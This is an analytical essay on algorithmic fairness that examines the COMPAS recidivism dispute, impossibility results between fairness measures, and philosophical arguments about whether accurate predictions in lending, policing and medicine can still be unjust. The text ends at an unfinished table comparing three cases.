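The news organisation ProPublica made COMPAS famous in May 2016 with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The comparison is weak evidence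 about the effect of race, because age was the best predictor of a higher score in the journalists' analysis. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", other things being equal.

The full data are better evidence. The journalists matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated medium and high scores together as a flag. These percentages come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

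| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white people were much more likely than black people to have a low score. Northpointe replied that a flag was about equally likely to be correct for both groups, and that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. Both sets of figures come from the same counts.

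Northpointe also objected to treating medium scores as flags. This objection fails because the gap grows when only high scores count. Black defendants who were not rearrested were then three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* points out that a flag was weaker evidence against a black defendant. Among black defendants, those who were rearrested were 1.6 times as likely to have been flagged as those who were not, compared with 2.2 times among white defendants. But the response wrongly concludes from this that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged black one. The table shows that 59% of flagged white defendants were rearrested, compared with 63% of flagged black defendants. The rate was higher for flagged black defendants, even though a flag was weaker evidence against them, because black defendants had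 a higher rearrest rate overall.

ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, past offences, the current charge and later rearrest. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't show that the software responds to race, which is not one of its inputs. Other answers on the COMPAS questionnaire, which the regression left out, might explain the gap.

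ProPublica also made an error in preparing the data. It dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not been rearrested, but kept them if they had. Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, while the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. If those two rates didn't change at all, the share of flagged people who were rearrested would fall from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and makes the tool look less useful.

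COMPAS did worse on Northpointe's standard when the journalists compared women with men. Of the women with high scores, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who interpreted a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why the measures conflict

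Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could meet both sides' demands. Let p be a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags in that group that are correct.

In a group of N people, pN will be rearrested. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who will not be rearrested, and N cancels out:

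FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the right-hand side must differ, and so must their false positive rates. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People who will be rearrested | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 325 | 260 |
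| Wrong flags | 217 | 173 |
| People who will not be rearrested | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The calculation didn't involve anyone's motives, so a gap like this would appear even if the designers had no prejudice. The gap alone therefore can't show that they were prejudiced.

The designers could equalise the error rates instead. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 35% in each group, 65% of the flags in group A would be correct but only 55% of those in group B. The tool would also flag 50% of group A and 47% of group B, so the selection rates would still differ slightly.

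The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if flags are never wrong, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups, or if the tool flags nobody, which would make it useless. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores without a threshold. A calibrated score can have the same average in both groups, both among people who go on to reoffend and among those who do not, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

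Outside those cases, the size of the conflict varies. Chouldechova found that letting PPV differ by a few points between groups allows a wide range of error rates. Without that leeway, equalizing one error rate can greatly increase another. In Broward County, lowering black defendants' false positive rate to the white rate while keeping PPV at the white level of 59% would require the tool to miss about 70% of the black defendants who were later rearrested.

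The effect of the gap in error rates depends on what courts do with flagged defendants. In Chouldechova's simplest case, flagged defendants get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a 12-month range and the Broward rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 12 × 0.214 = 2.6 months more than white ones. If courts instead gave flagged defendants drug treatment or help finding a job, the same scores would lead to more support for black defendants.

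### Coins and people

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that unequal error rates need not involve any unfairness. Imagine that everyone in two rooms holds a coin with its true chance of landing heads printed on it. A forecaster reads each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The forecaster ignores which room people are in, and nobody could make better predictions. With invented numbers:

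| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 with a 70% chance, 40 with a 20% chance | 50 with a 60% chance, 50 with a 40% chance |
| Expected heads | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are correct | 70% | 60% |

In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms have equal base rates but differ in selection rates, both error rates and predictive parity. Room 2 has more errors only because its coins are closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. Only calibration holds, because coins marked 70% land heads 70% of the time in either room. Hedden concluded that none of the usual group measures except calibration is necessary for fairness.

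A reply to Hedden, summarised on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that these measures are not necessary for every system but denies that the argument applies to most systems in use today. A coin has its own true chance of landing heads, but a defendant has no equivalent, so software has to estimate the defendant's risk from the behaviour of other people with similar records. If developers collected worse information about one group, or picked inputs that work better for another, they could have caused the higher error rate. This is a good argument against using the coins to dismiss unequal error rates altogether. But the rates are only a reason to investigate, since they could also arise because one group's behaviour is harder to predict.

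In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman gave the best-known defence of comparing errors. She argues that calibration concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the official does. Any threshold trades false positives against false negatives, so the ratio between them matters. In Broward County there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, a ratio of 1.5. Among white defendants there were 349 false positives and 461 false negatives, a ratio of 0.76. It looks as if the county was twice as willing to burden harmless people when they were black.

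But a single threshold can produce different ratios in different groups. The forecaster in the coin example treats every coin alike, yet makes 18 false positives and 8 false negatives in room 1, a ratio of 2.25, and 20 of each in room 2, a ratio of 1. One has to look at an institution's threshold to find out how it weighs the two errors. Hellman's actual claim survives this objection because she argues only that unequal ratios are grounds for suspecting unfairness, not that they are unfair in themselves.

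Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose a tool wrongly flags as high risk 400 of the 1,000 people in a group who will not reoffend. If the police then arrest another 1,000 harmless people from the same group, and the tool gives them all low scores, the false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%. No one is better off, and 1,000 people have been arrested needlessly. In a talk abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

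Goel adds that calibration offers little guarantee of fair decisions, which a dishonest lender could exploit. Suppose the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and half of a group's 1,000 applicants have a 95% chance while the other half have a 55% chance. With full information, it would lend to the first 500. If it ignores the information that distinguishes the two halves and scores everyone at the group's average of 75%, its scores are still calibrated, but nobody in the group gets a loan.

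It is also debatable whether fairness always requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias. Of the candidates an interviewer rates as "strong", 80% of local graduates and 70% of foreign ones might turn out well, and few would call this an injustice to either group. That seems right when the difference is harmless, but much less so if women lost jobs because an interviewer consistently underrated them. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, likewise conclude that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how an institution uses the predictions.

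Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, offer a more useful way to read all these measures. One first decides what each person ought to receive, and group statistics can then show whether a system's mistakes fall mainly on one group. This explains why the two sides in the Broward County dispute talked past each other. If justice requires releasing everyone who would not reoffend, each false positive is a mistake, and black defendants suffered far more of them. If it requires releasing only people below a certain level of risk, detaining someone above that level, say at 70%, is not a mistake, even if that person would not have reoffended. A group statistic can therefore be evidence of moral bias only after someone has stated and defended a principle for what people ought to receive.

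Equality between groups may not be valuable in itself either. The county could have equalized the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 318 white defendants, but this would not have helped any black defendants.

### Does race cause higher scores?

Researchers can also ask whether the same person would have received a different score if they had been of another race. Beigang lists a standard of this kind, counterfactual fairness, among the most widely discussed. It can't be tested directly, so Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared black people in the COMPAS data with others who had similar recorded characteristics. One method weights people so that the groups match. Another keeps only people with a close match in the other group. A third, a causal forest, combines many decision trees that sort people into similar sets, then compares scores within the sets. Across these methods, black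 people's scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of similar people, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that race causes higher scores.

The methods can only adjust for what is in the data. The article says it controls for criminal history and socioeconomic status, but its list of variables contains neither past arrests nor income. It does contain a recommended supervision level, which presumably depends on the score itself. Past arrests clearly matter. Chouldechova found that among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for past offences, age, sex and the type of charge. A substantial gap remains, but the evidence does not show that all of it is the effect of race. The article also describes the 12% to 19% in one place as a gap in reoffending, but the variable it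 analysed was the COMPAS score, so the figures don't measure reoffending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that common models make the bias worse. In the COMPAS ratings, black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high-risk. When the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict those ratings, the figure rose to 2.66 in its outputs. But this compares COMPAS with a model trained to imitate it, so it doesn't show that COMPAS exaggerates the bias in arrest records.

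The increase may come from forcing the model to answer yes or no. Suppose COMPAS rates 60 out of 100 people with one kind of record as high-risk, and 40 out of 100 with another. A model that picks the likelier answer each time will rate all of the first hundred as high-risk and none of the second. The difference between the two groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100, and if black people are more likely to have the first kind of record, the racial gap widens too. An agency could avoid most of this by keeping the model's probabilities. The finding is still a fair warning to agencies that turn scores into yes-or-no labels.

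### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Earlier research had argued that making risk scores fairer costs public safety, because courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested this by forcing their model towards equal selection rates, and in a separate run towards equal error rates. They then checked the results against two years of rearrest records. The figures below are calculated from their counts for 1,244 people:

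| | Equal selection rates: before | After | Equal error rates: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged as high-risk | 35% | 2% | 48% | 25% |
| Others flagged as high-risk | 13% | 1% | 22% | 10% |
| People wrongly flagged | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| People rated low-risk but later rearrested | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Correct about rearrest | 74.2% | 65.9% | 76.5% | 75.9% |

The model reached nearly equal selection rates by flagging almost nobody. It rated 98% of people low-risk and was barely more accurate than calling everyone low-risk, which would have been right 64.5% of the time. This is close to the useless exception of a tool that satisfies every comparison because it flags nobody.

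The run aimed at equal error rates is more encouraging. Overall accuracy hardly fell, and wrongful flags dropped by 102, though the model missed 110 more people who were later rearrested. Measured against the rearrest records, the error rates were still unequal after the change, with the model wrongly flagging 7.5% of black people who were not rearrested and 2.7% of others. Much of the change resembles the effect of a county raising its threshold for everyone.

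Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that predicting rearrest less accurately is not a real loss, because arrests are a biased measure of crime. That can be true, as in the invented town, where equal scores fitted the records worse but were closer to actual offending.

However, a correction for biased arrest records has to change scores in the right direction. If police miss more offences by white people, some white defendants appear less risky than they are, and their scores should be raised. The model with equal selection rates instead stopped flagging 190 people who were later arrested. Some of those arrests may have been wrongful, in which case the records overstate how many offenders the model missed. But unless many were wrongful, most of the 190 had offended, and undetected offences by other people the model didn't flag would add to the number it missed.

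Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness constraint can overcorrect. They say the constraint doesn't reduce safety if its correction is no larger than the racial bias in arrests, but they don't measure that bias for the people in their test. Equal selection rates would be the right correction if the groups offended equally often, which is disputed, especially for violent crime.

Their argument about which crimes should count is stronger. A court deciding whether to release someone is mainly concerned with violence, and the COMPAS label includes minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. In ProPublica's data, 2,809 of 6,172 defendants were rearrested for something, but only 652 of the 4,020 in its analysis of violent crime were rearrested for violence. Many of the extra misses may therefore have involved people who posed little danger. COMPAS's own violence score was poor,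 since only 20% of the people it predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

The article argues that fairness constraints could even make predictions of violent crime more accurate. It doesn't test this, although ProPublica's data record violent rearrests and would allow at least a rough test. So the inference holds only in part. Lower accuracy in predicting rearrest doesn't prove that fairness constraints reduce public safety, but they still might, and a model that flags 2% of people would probably be little use for finding the dangerous ones.

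To check whether the results apply beyond criminal justice, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite an earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou of American mortgage applications from 2019. A standard model increased the racial bias in lenders' decisions by more than 13%. A fairness constraint then cut the gap in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of others rose by 6%. Accuracy fell by about 15 points for black applicants and 2 points for others, while the false positive rate rose by 362%.

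Here a false positive is an application that the model approved but a lender had refused. The data record lenders' decisions but not whether borrowers repaid, so they can't show how many of the 7,772 additional black applicants would have kept up their payments. If lenders had been turning away good borrowers, many of these false positives corrected the lenders' mistakes. If not, some of the people the constraint was meant to help would have taken on loans they couldn't afford. The arrest records leave the same uncertainty about Broward County. When a fairer model's predictions differ from past decisions, only an independent measure of the outcome can show whether the predictions are right.

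## Which moral principles accurate predictions can violate

Suppose an independent check confirms a lender's prediction that an applicant with $5,000 in savings is more likely to miss payments than one with $40,000. The first applicant has less because redlining kept their grandparents from getting a mortgage. The lender would refuse anyone with the same chance of repaying, whatever their race. If refusing this applicant is still wrong, it must be for a reason other than inaccuracy.

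Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) that such cases will remain even as record-keeping improves, because the lower wages, poorer health and missing skills that injustice has caused are real.

On some accounts the lender has not discriminated, but that doesn't settle whether it should have refused the loan. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) treats a procedure as non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across demographic groups, and treats distributive justice as a separate matter. That may be a sensible way to use the word "discrimination".

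### Relevant traits and chosen traits

A familiar principle is that institutions should judge people only by traits that bear on the decision. A lender may consider an applicant's savings but not their religion. This principle rules out decisions based on prejudice or whim, but it permits a lender to refuse someone with little savings, because savings affect repayment.

Fairness also sometimes requires an institution to ignore relevant differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airports, which scan every bag even though some passengers are much less likely than others to carry something forbidden. The example doesn't apply directly to lending, because a scan is a small burden that everyone can share, while a lender can't divide a mortgage among all its applicants.

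To support the applicant's complaint, the principle needs the stronger premise that people should bear burdens only for things they chose or could have avoided. The applicant did not choose their grandparents, so under this premise the lender should not count the missing inheritance against them.

The principle that people should not gain or lose by what they did not choose would rule out many other grounds for selection. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary society that gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them by a contest at the age of sixteen. Warriors' children have an advantage because they are better fed and trained. Giving every child the same training would remove that advantage, but a clumsy child would still lose for lack of a talent that nobody chooses. An algorithm can't separate effort from good fortune afterwards,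 because upbringing shapes both. Strictly applied, the principle would even stop a hospital from preferring surgeons with naturally steady hands.

If a defender of the principle allows unchosen traits to count when a job requires them, a lender could also count savings, because repaying a loan requires money. The principle works better as a limit on blame. A court that lengthens a sentence because of the defendant's neighbourhood punishes that person for something they did not do, and one can object to this without restricting what lenders and hospitals may consider.

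### Respect for the individual

Another complaint is that a risk score treats someone as a type of person. If respecting people as agents means judging them by their own decisions, then an institution fails to respect them when it refuses or detains them because of scores based on how others with similar records have behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem called "evidentiary unfairness". Poor people who would repay a loan struggle to show it, because they share so many traits with people who would not.

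Taken strictly, this complaint would rule out most human judgment too. A bank manager who trusts an applicant because she has held the same job for ten years also relies on how other people with steady jobs behave. Loi and colleagues add that people can be predictable and still have free will. They imagine two tools for predicting reoffending, one that uses income and postcode and another that uses stress hormones and heart rate. Both ignore a person's capacity to deliberate, but Loi and colleagues expect many people to find the physiological tool less troubling. If so, disrespect for agency can't be the whole problem with the tool that uses income and postcode. But many people would be horrified to see a court detain someone because of a hormone level.

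A more workable version, which the Encyclopedia attributes to the law professor Benjamin Eidelson, lets institutions use generalisations if they also consider how a person's own choices set them apart. For example, a lender would have to consider whether an applicant has always paid the rent. According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jorgensen argues that people are entitled to know what affects their scores so that they can decide how to act. That is a good objection to Allegheny County's "ever-in" variables, which no parent can change. But neither argument would rule out refusing a loan if the lender had published its criteria, studied the applicant's whole record and correctly concluded that the risk was high.

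In some versions of the argument, a decision is disrespectful because of what it expresses about people. Sahlgren (2020) applies such a theory in a master's thesis, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, and concludes that algorithmic discrimination might, in limited cases, be morally neutral if nobody knew about it. But an applicant who is denied a house because of a secret score still has no house, so what the decision expresses can't be all that matters.

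### Carrying an old wrong forward

Hellman's answer depends on how the applicant came to be poor. She bases it on an old legal idea. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) cites a 1969 case in which an American court prohibited a company's seniority system because it effectively kept black workers out of better-paid jobs.

She defines compounding an injustice as taking an earlier wrong, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting and thereby making the harm worse. She argues that this is always a moral reason against the action, though other reasons can outweigh it. The lender refuses the loan because of the applicant's low savings, which are an effect of discrimination, and the refusal means the applicant loses a house as well as an inheritance. The lender therefore has a moral reason to approve the loan.

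Hellman's clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman called Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so the higher price is accurate. Suppose the normal risk is 0.1%, the risk for abused women is 0.3% and the policy pays $200,000. Without overheads, the accurate prices are $200 and $600. If one customer in fifty is an abused woman, the insurer could instead charge everyone $208. Hellman thinks insurers should stop charging abuse victims more, and suggests spreading the cost in this way. But if only one insurer did this, its competitors could offer most of its customers $200, so the change might require a law.

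Hellman extends the duty not to deepen injustice to less direct cases. In one example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills, and she lacks them because her school received an unjustly small share of public money. Although the employer didn't underfund the school, it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them, and Hellman thinks this makes it partly responsible for deepening the injustice. Even so, the duty might help Aliyah only against a slightly better-qualified candidate. In other cases it is too weak to change the decision. For instance, someone may leave a violent partner even if the partner is violent because of past abuse.

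Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a state uses a personality test to decide which prisoners are safe to release early, and one prisoner does badly because of childhood abuse. Eidelson argues that if the trait would predict violence whatever had caused it, the state is responding to the trait and not to the abuse, and it owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone else who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their situation.

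Eidelson offers two other explanations of Amy's case: Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and an insurer that uses her abuse to set prices may seem to find that abuse acceptable. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, similarly argues that some of the appeal of Hellman's duty comes from a separate duty of proportionality. He also argues that institutions can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone.

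Two hypothetical loan applicants have $5,000 each and the same chance of repaying. One applicant's family lost its money through discrimination, and the other's lost it in a flood. On Hellman's view, the lender has a reason to help the first applicant that does not apply to the second. She is open to a further duty not to compound misfortune, but if that duty were equally strong, the injustice would make no difference to what the lender should do. According to Eidelson, Hellman has replied that their intuitions may differ. The duty not to compound injustice is most convincing when the wrong is an input, as it is for Amy. It is less convincing when an institution uses an ordinary measure such as savings or skill, which people can lack for many reasons.

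### The pattern of inequality

Eidelson's own objection to refusing the loan is that accurate selection helps preserve inequality that follows visible traits such as race, and this kind of inequality is especially harmful to society.

Self-confirming stereotypes cause part of the damage, as in Arrow's account of employers and training. Segregation makes the damage worse, because when someone's relatives and neighbours are also short of money and contacts, one person's setback harms the rest. Stigma also makes other people more likely to accept a group's suffering as normal. Eidelson's example is that America responded differently to crack cocaine in black communities than to opioids in white ones.

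The argument would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. It would also apply to an employer who knew exactly how well each applicant would perform. Real employers have to rely on predictions, and Eidelson thinks this makes the problem worse because disadvantaged people who would do well often don't look promising. Suppose 200 applicants would excel at a job, 140 from group A and 60 from group B. If 80% of those in A but only 40% of those in B have strong records, an employer who looks for strong records will find 112 from A and 24 from B. Group B makes up 30% of the people who would excel but only 18% of those the employer can identify.

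The number of institutions that use the same score also matters. If one bank refuses an applicant, they can try another, unless all the banks rely on the same model. Jain and colleagues are particularly concerned about measures that control access to many opportunities. Some employers have used credit scores to choose staff, so a poor score could keep someone from getting a job as well as a loan.

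Because Eidelson's argument depends on consequences, it doesn't support every loan. Eidelson accepts that a bank may be right to keep strict criteria if many of the extra borrowers would default and end up worse off. Zhang and Hosoi's lending model can be used to estimate when a loan would leave borrowers worse off. With the figures used earlier (a gain of 5 percentage points for paying on time and a loss of 10 for paying late), a loan on average helps only people with more than a two-thirds chance of paying on time. Someone with a 50% chance would lose 2.5 points on average.

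The argument's main weakness is that it does not explain why the applicant would have a personal complaint. It would not support lending to a white applicant with the same $5,000 and the same risk, because approving that loan would not change the racial pattern. Eidelson acknowledges this and recognises a separate reason to give priority to people who are undeservedly badly off, which would cover both applicants. But the argument also applies to some cases that Hellman's duty does not cover. For example, a prison that unnecessarily requires its guards to be tall will exclude many women, although nobody has wronged women by making them shorter than men.

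### Models that work worse for some people

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a predictive model can itself be unjust, whatever decisions follow from it. In their view, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones.

In an earlier example, one model was slightly more accurate for a majority and another was much more accurate for a minority. Switching from the first to the second would lower accuracy for the majority by 3 percentage points and raise it for the minority by 25, so if the minority is systematically disadvantaged, the first model is probably unjust by this principle.

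Lazar and Stone give two reasons for this priority. The first is that medical research, cameras and many other ways of understanding the world already work better for advantaged people, because their makers treat those people as the norm, and correcting this helps to remedy past injustice. The second is that developers should avoid adding to the practices that sustain it. The fault is more serious if a powerful organisation such as a state endorses the model, and less serious if the difference in performance comes from an innocent statistical effect like the one in Hedden's coin example.

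It is unclear what counts as "disproportionate". Giving up 3 points to gain 25 is an easy choice, but giving up 10 to gain 12 is not. The principle also doesn't cover the applicant with $5,000, since a lender could use a model that is equally accurate for everyone and still refuse that applicant. The principle is more useful for people with thin credit files, because lenders could collect better evidence about them.

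### A test using a fairer world

Loi and colleagues compare two imaginary ways of deciding where to send police. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras placed evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, software searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

If segregated neighbourhoods have more violent crime, both systems will send more police there and expose more innocent residents to mistaken stops. Yet Loi and colleagues think the forecasts are less fair. They argue that Hellman's duty can't explain the difference, since both systems add to burdens that began with injustice, and that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain it either, since both systems operate in the same unjust society.

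Their explanation is that the forecasts are informative only because of the injustice. They propose testing whether evidence would still be informative in a possible world much like ours but without the relevant injustice. An investigator first works out why the evidence predicts the outcome and whether structural injustice is part of the reason. If it is, the investigator judges whether the evidence would still predict the outcome without that injustice. If it wouldn't, the evidence fails the test.

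A segregated neighbourhood's crime record predicts further crime partly because redlining and disinvestment left the area with poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty. Loi and colleagues think that without redlining and disinvestment, crime would be more evenly spread and the record would be a poor guide, so it fails the test. Past thefts at a busy station predict more thefts because crowds are distracted and thieves can disappear into them. This would also be true in a just city, so the station's record passes. Camera footage passes too, because a camera would record an attacker in any society.

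The test is easier to apply to one piece of evidence than to a whole system. Loi and colleagues count PredPol among the systems with this problem, but say that a tool responding to a run of break-ins on one block would be acceptable. PredPol's formula uses both kinds of evidence, one in its background rate and the other in its aftershock term. Some evidence would also lose only part of its predictive value in a world without segregation. An area full of bars, for example, might have five times the average assault rate today and twice the average in that world, and it is unclear whether its record passes the test.

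Suppose a hospital has 100 doses of a scarce drug that works for 70% of patients without type 2 diabetes but only 40% of patients with it, because of how the disease affects the body. Injustice has made diabetes more common in some communities, but the drug would work less well for diabetic patients in any society, so a diabetes diagnosis passes the test. If the hospital ignored the diagnosis and gave half the doses to diabetic patients, the drug would work for 55 people, compared with 70 if all the doses went to patients without diabetes.

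Now suppose the drug also works for only 40% of patients in unstable housing, because they miss follow-up appointments or have nowhere to store it. Unstable housing predicts poor results as accurately as diabetes does, but Loi and colleagues think it fails the test because it would no longer predict them in a society with equal access to care. The hospital might also raise the success rate to 65% by providing transport and safe storage, whereas practical help would not change how diabetes affects the drug.

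That difference may explain the example better than injustice does. A patient whose home had burned down would have the same trouble with appointments and storage, and the same help would solve it. The hospital should offer that help to both patients, whether they lost their homes because of an injustice or an accident.

### Burdens and help

For Loi and colleagues, evidence that fails the test can still be used. Failure is a reason for caution about using the evidence punitively, which for them includes sending more patrols and restricting people's liberty, or using it to withhold treatment. When an institution wants to help, failure is an additional reason to act. For example, if injustice has raised the risk of diabetes in a community, that strengthens the case for offering prevention programmes there.

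The same record can therefore justify one response but not another. A city might hesitate to use a segregated neighbourhood's crime figures to justify more searches, but still use them to decide where to improve street lighting or pay for mediation between residents. When evidence passes the test, the test adds no restriction on the response. A blood alcohol reading, for example, could lead to a driving ban or an offer of treatment.

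Many interventions both help and burden people. Loi and colleagues accept that residents might see police as supportive if officers acted like helpful neighbours. A child welfare investigation may protect a child while frightening the parents, and Austria's employment service could describe cheaper counselling as help even when it replaced expensive training. An agency's own description of an intervention is a poor guide, so it is better to look at what people stand to lose and whether they can refuse.

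When help is scarce, giving it to one person means withholding it from another. A hospital that spends its budget on transport for patients in unstable housing may have less for patients with diabetes, whose illness may also have an unjust cause.

### Imagining the world without the injustice

One objection to the test is that nobody can observe a society in which segregation never happened. Loi and colleagues answer that people need only reasonable confidence, based on evidence about causes. In a just society, an eyewitness could still describe a fleeing thief, but lenders could probably learn little from a postcode about whether someone would repay.

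The test is harder to apply to past convictions than to these examples, and risk scores such as COMPAS depend heavily on past convictions. Loi and colleagues write that without racial discrimination, the link between earlier convictions and future crime "could well disappear". Eidelson thinks the link would surely exist even without such injustice. Eidelson is probably right, since people would differ in temperament and habits in any society, but neither view rests on direct evidence. The test is therefore least certain for some of the most disputed predictions.

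A second objection is that the injustice can't be isolated. Critics of earlier tests pointed out that one can't change a person's race while holding everything else constant, because race affects where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they can get. Loi and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining that an unjust practice, such as redlining, is removed instead. But removing redlining would also change almost everything about American cities. Loi and colleagues reply that some causes, such as a camera's optics or a drug's chemistry, don't depend on injustice. That is true, but most inputs to a credit or crime model are social facts, which are much harder to separate from their history.

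Whether the applicant's savings pass the test depends on which injustices people imagine away. Without redlining, the applicant would probably have more money, but anyone who had only $5,000 would still be more likely to miss payments after losing a job, so savings pass, as diabetes does. In a society with generous unemployment benefits, however, low savings might predict very little, and they would fail, as unstable housing does. People disagree for political reasons about whether the lack of such benefits is an injustice. The test helps them examine why a prediction works, but it doesn't settle that disagreement or determine which social arrangements are unjust.

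### The case for using accurate predictions

People who defend the use of accurate predictions also appeal to moral principles. One concerns the victims of crime, many of whom live in disadvantaged areas. Citing Risse and Zeckhauser, Loi and colleagues acknowledge the argument that more policing can benefit minority residents by reducing crime.

Suppose one neighbourhood has 100 assaults a year and another has 20, and a patrol prevents 10% of the assaults wherever it works. It would prevent 10 if it worked only in the first neighbourhood and 2 if it worked only in the second. If it divided its time equally, it would prevent 6, so there would be four more assaults in total than if it stayed in the first. Segregation may be the reason the first neighbourhood is more dangerous, but the additional victims there would be people who live with its effects. Leaving them less protected could add to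 the harm of the original injustice, just as unnecessary searches could.

This is a strong argument against ignoring where violence happens. How far it justifies a particular patrol depends on whether the patrol prevents crime and how many harmless people it stops. The evidence that prediction software improves on an ordinary crime map is weak. Danger in a neighbourhood also does not give an officer a reason to search a particular resident.

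Ignoring information also has drawbacks. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that excluding inputs linked to race, adjusting algorithms to equalise predictions and rejecting algorithms altogether are superficial remedies at best and can do harm. Without a score, an official will still make predictions, perhaps worse ones. In the invented examples, ignoring Amy's abuse adds $8 to each ordinary customer's premium, which is easy to accept, but ignoring diabetes means that the drug doesn't work for 15 more people, which is not. A principle that equally requires ignoring the information in both cases is hard to defend.

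A lender might also ask why it should pay for what federal agencies did in the 1930s. Hellman replies that the duty she proposes concerns how the lender treats a victim now, not compensation for the past. The lender is responsible for that choice even though it did not commit the earlier wrong. But avoiding the harm may cost the lender money. Eidelson compares the lender to a company that opens shops wherever customers need them. If thieves have just robbed a competitor near one site, the company may choose to wait, but Eidelson thinks waiting would be charity, and probably not the best use of it.

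The lender's complaint is reasonable if the business is small and its competitors make no similar sacrifice. It is much weaker if the decision-maker is a government that caused the harm through its own agencies and can spread the cost across all taxpayers.

Another reason to keep the predictions accurate is democratic. Lazar and Stone warn that engineers who adjust models to bring about their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. If the estimates are as accurate as possible, the people with authority over loans, patrols or treatment can decide openly how much to give up for the sake of justice, though they still need principles for making that decision.

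### Three cases compared

The table applies the principles to three decisions that use accurate predictions. A lender refuses the applicant with $5,000, a police force sends extra patrols to a segregated neighbourhood because of its crime record, and a hospital offers transport and storage to patients whose unstable housing makes their treatment likely to fail.

| Principle | Refusing the loan | Sending extra patrols | Offering practical help |
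|---|---|---|---|
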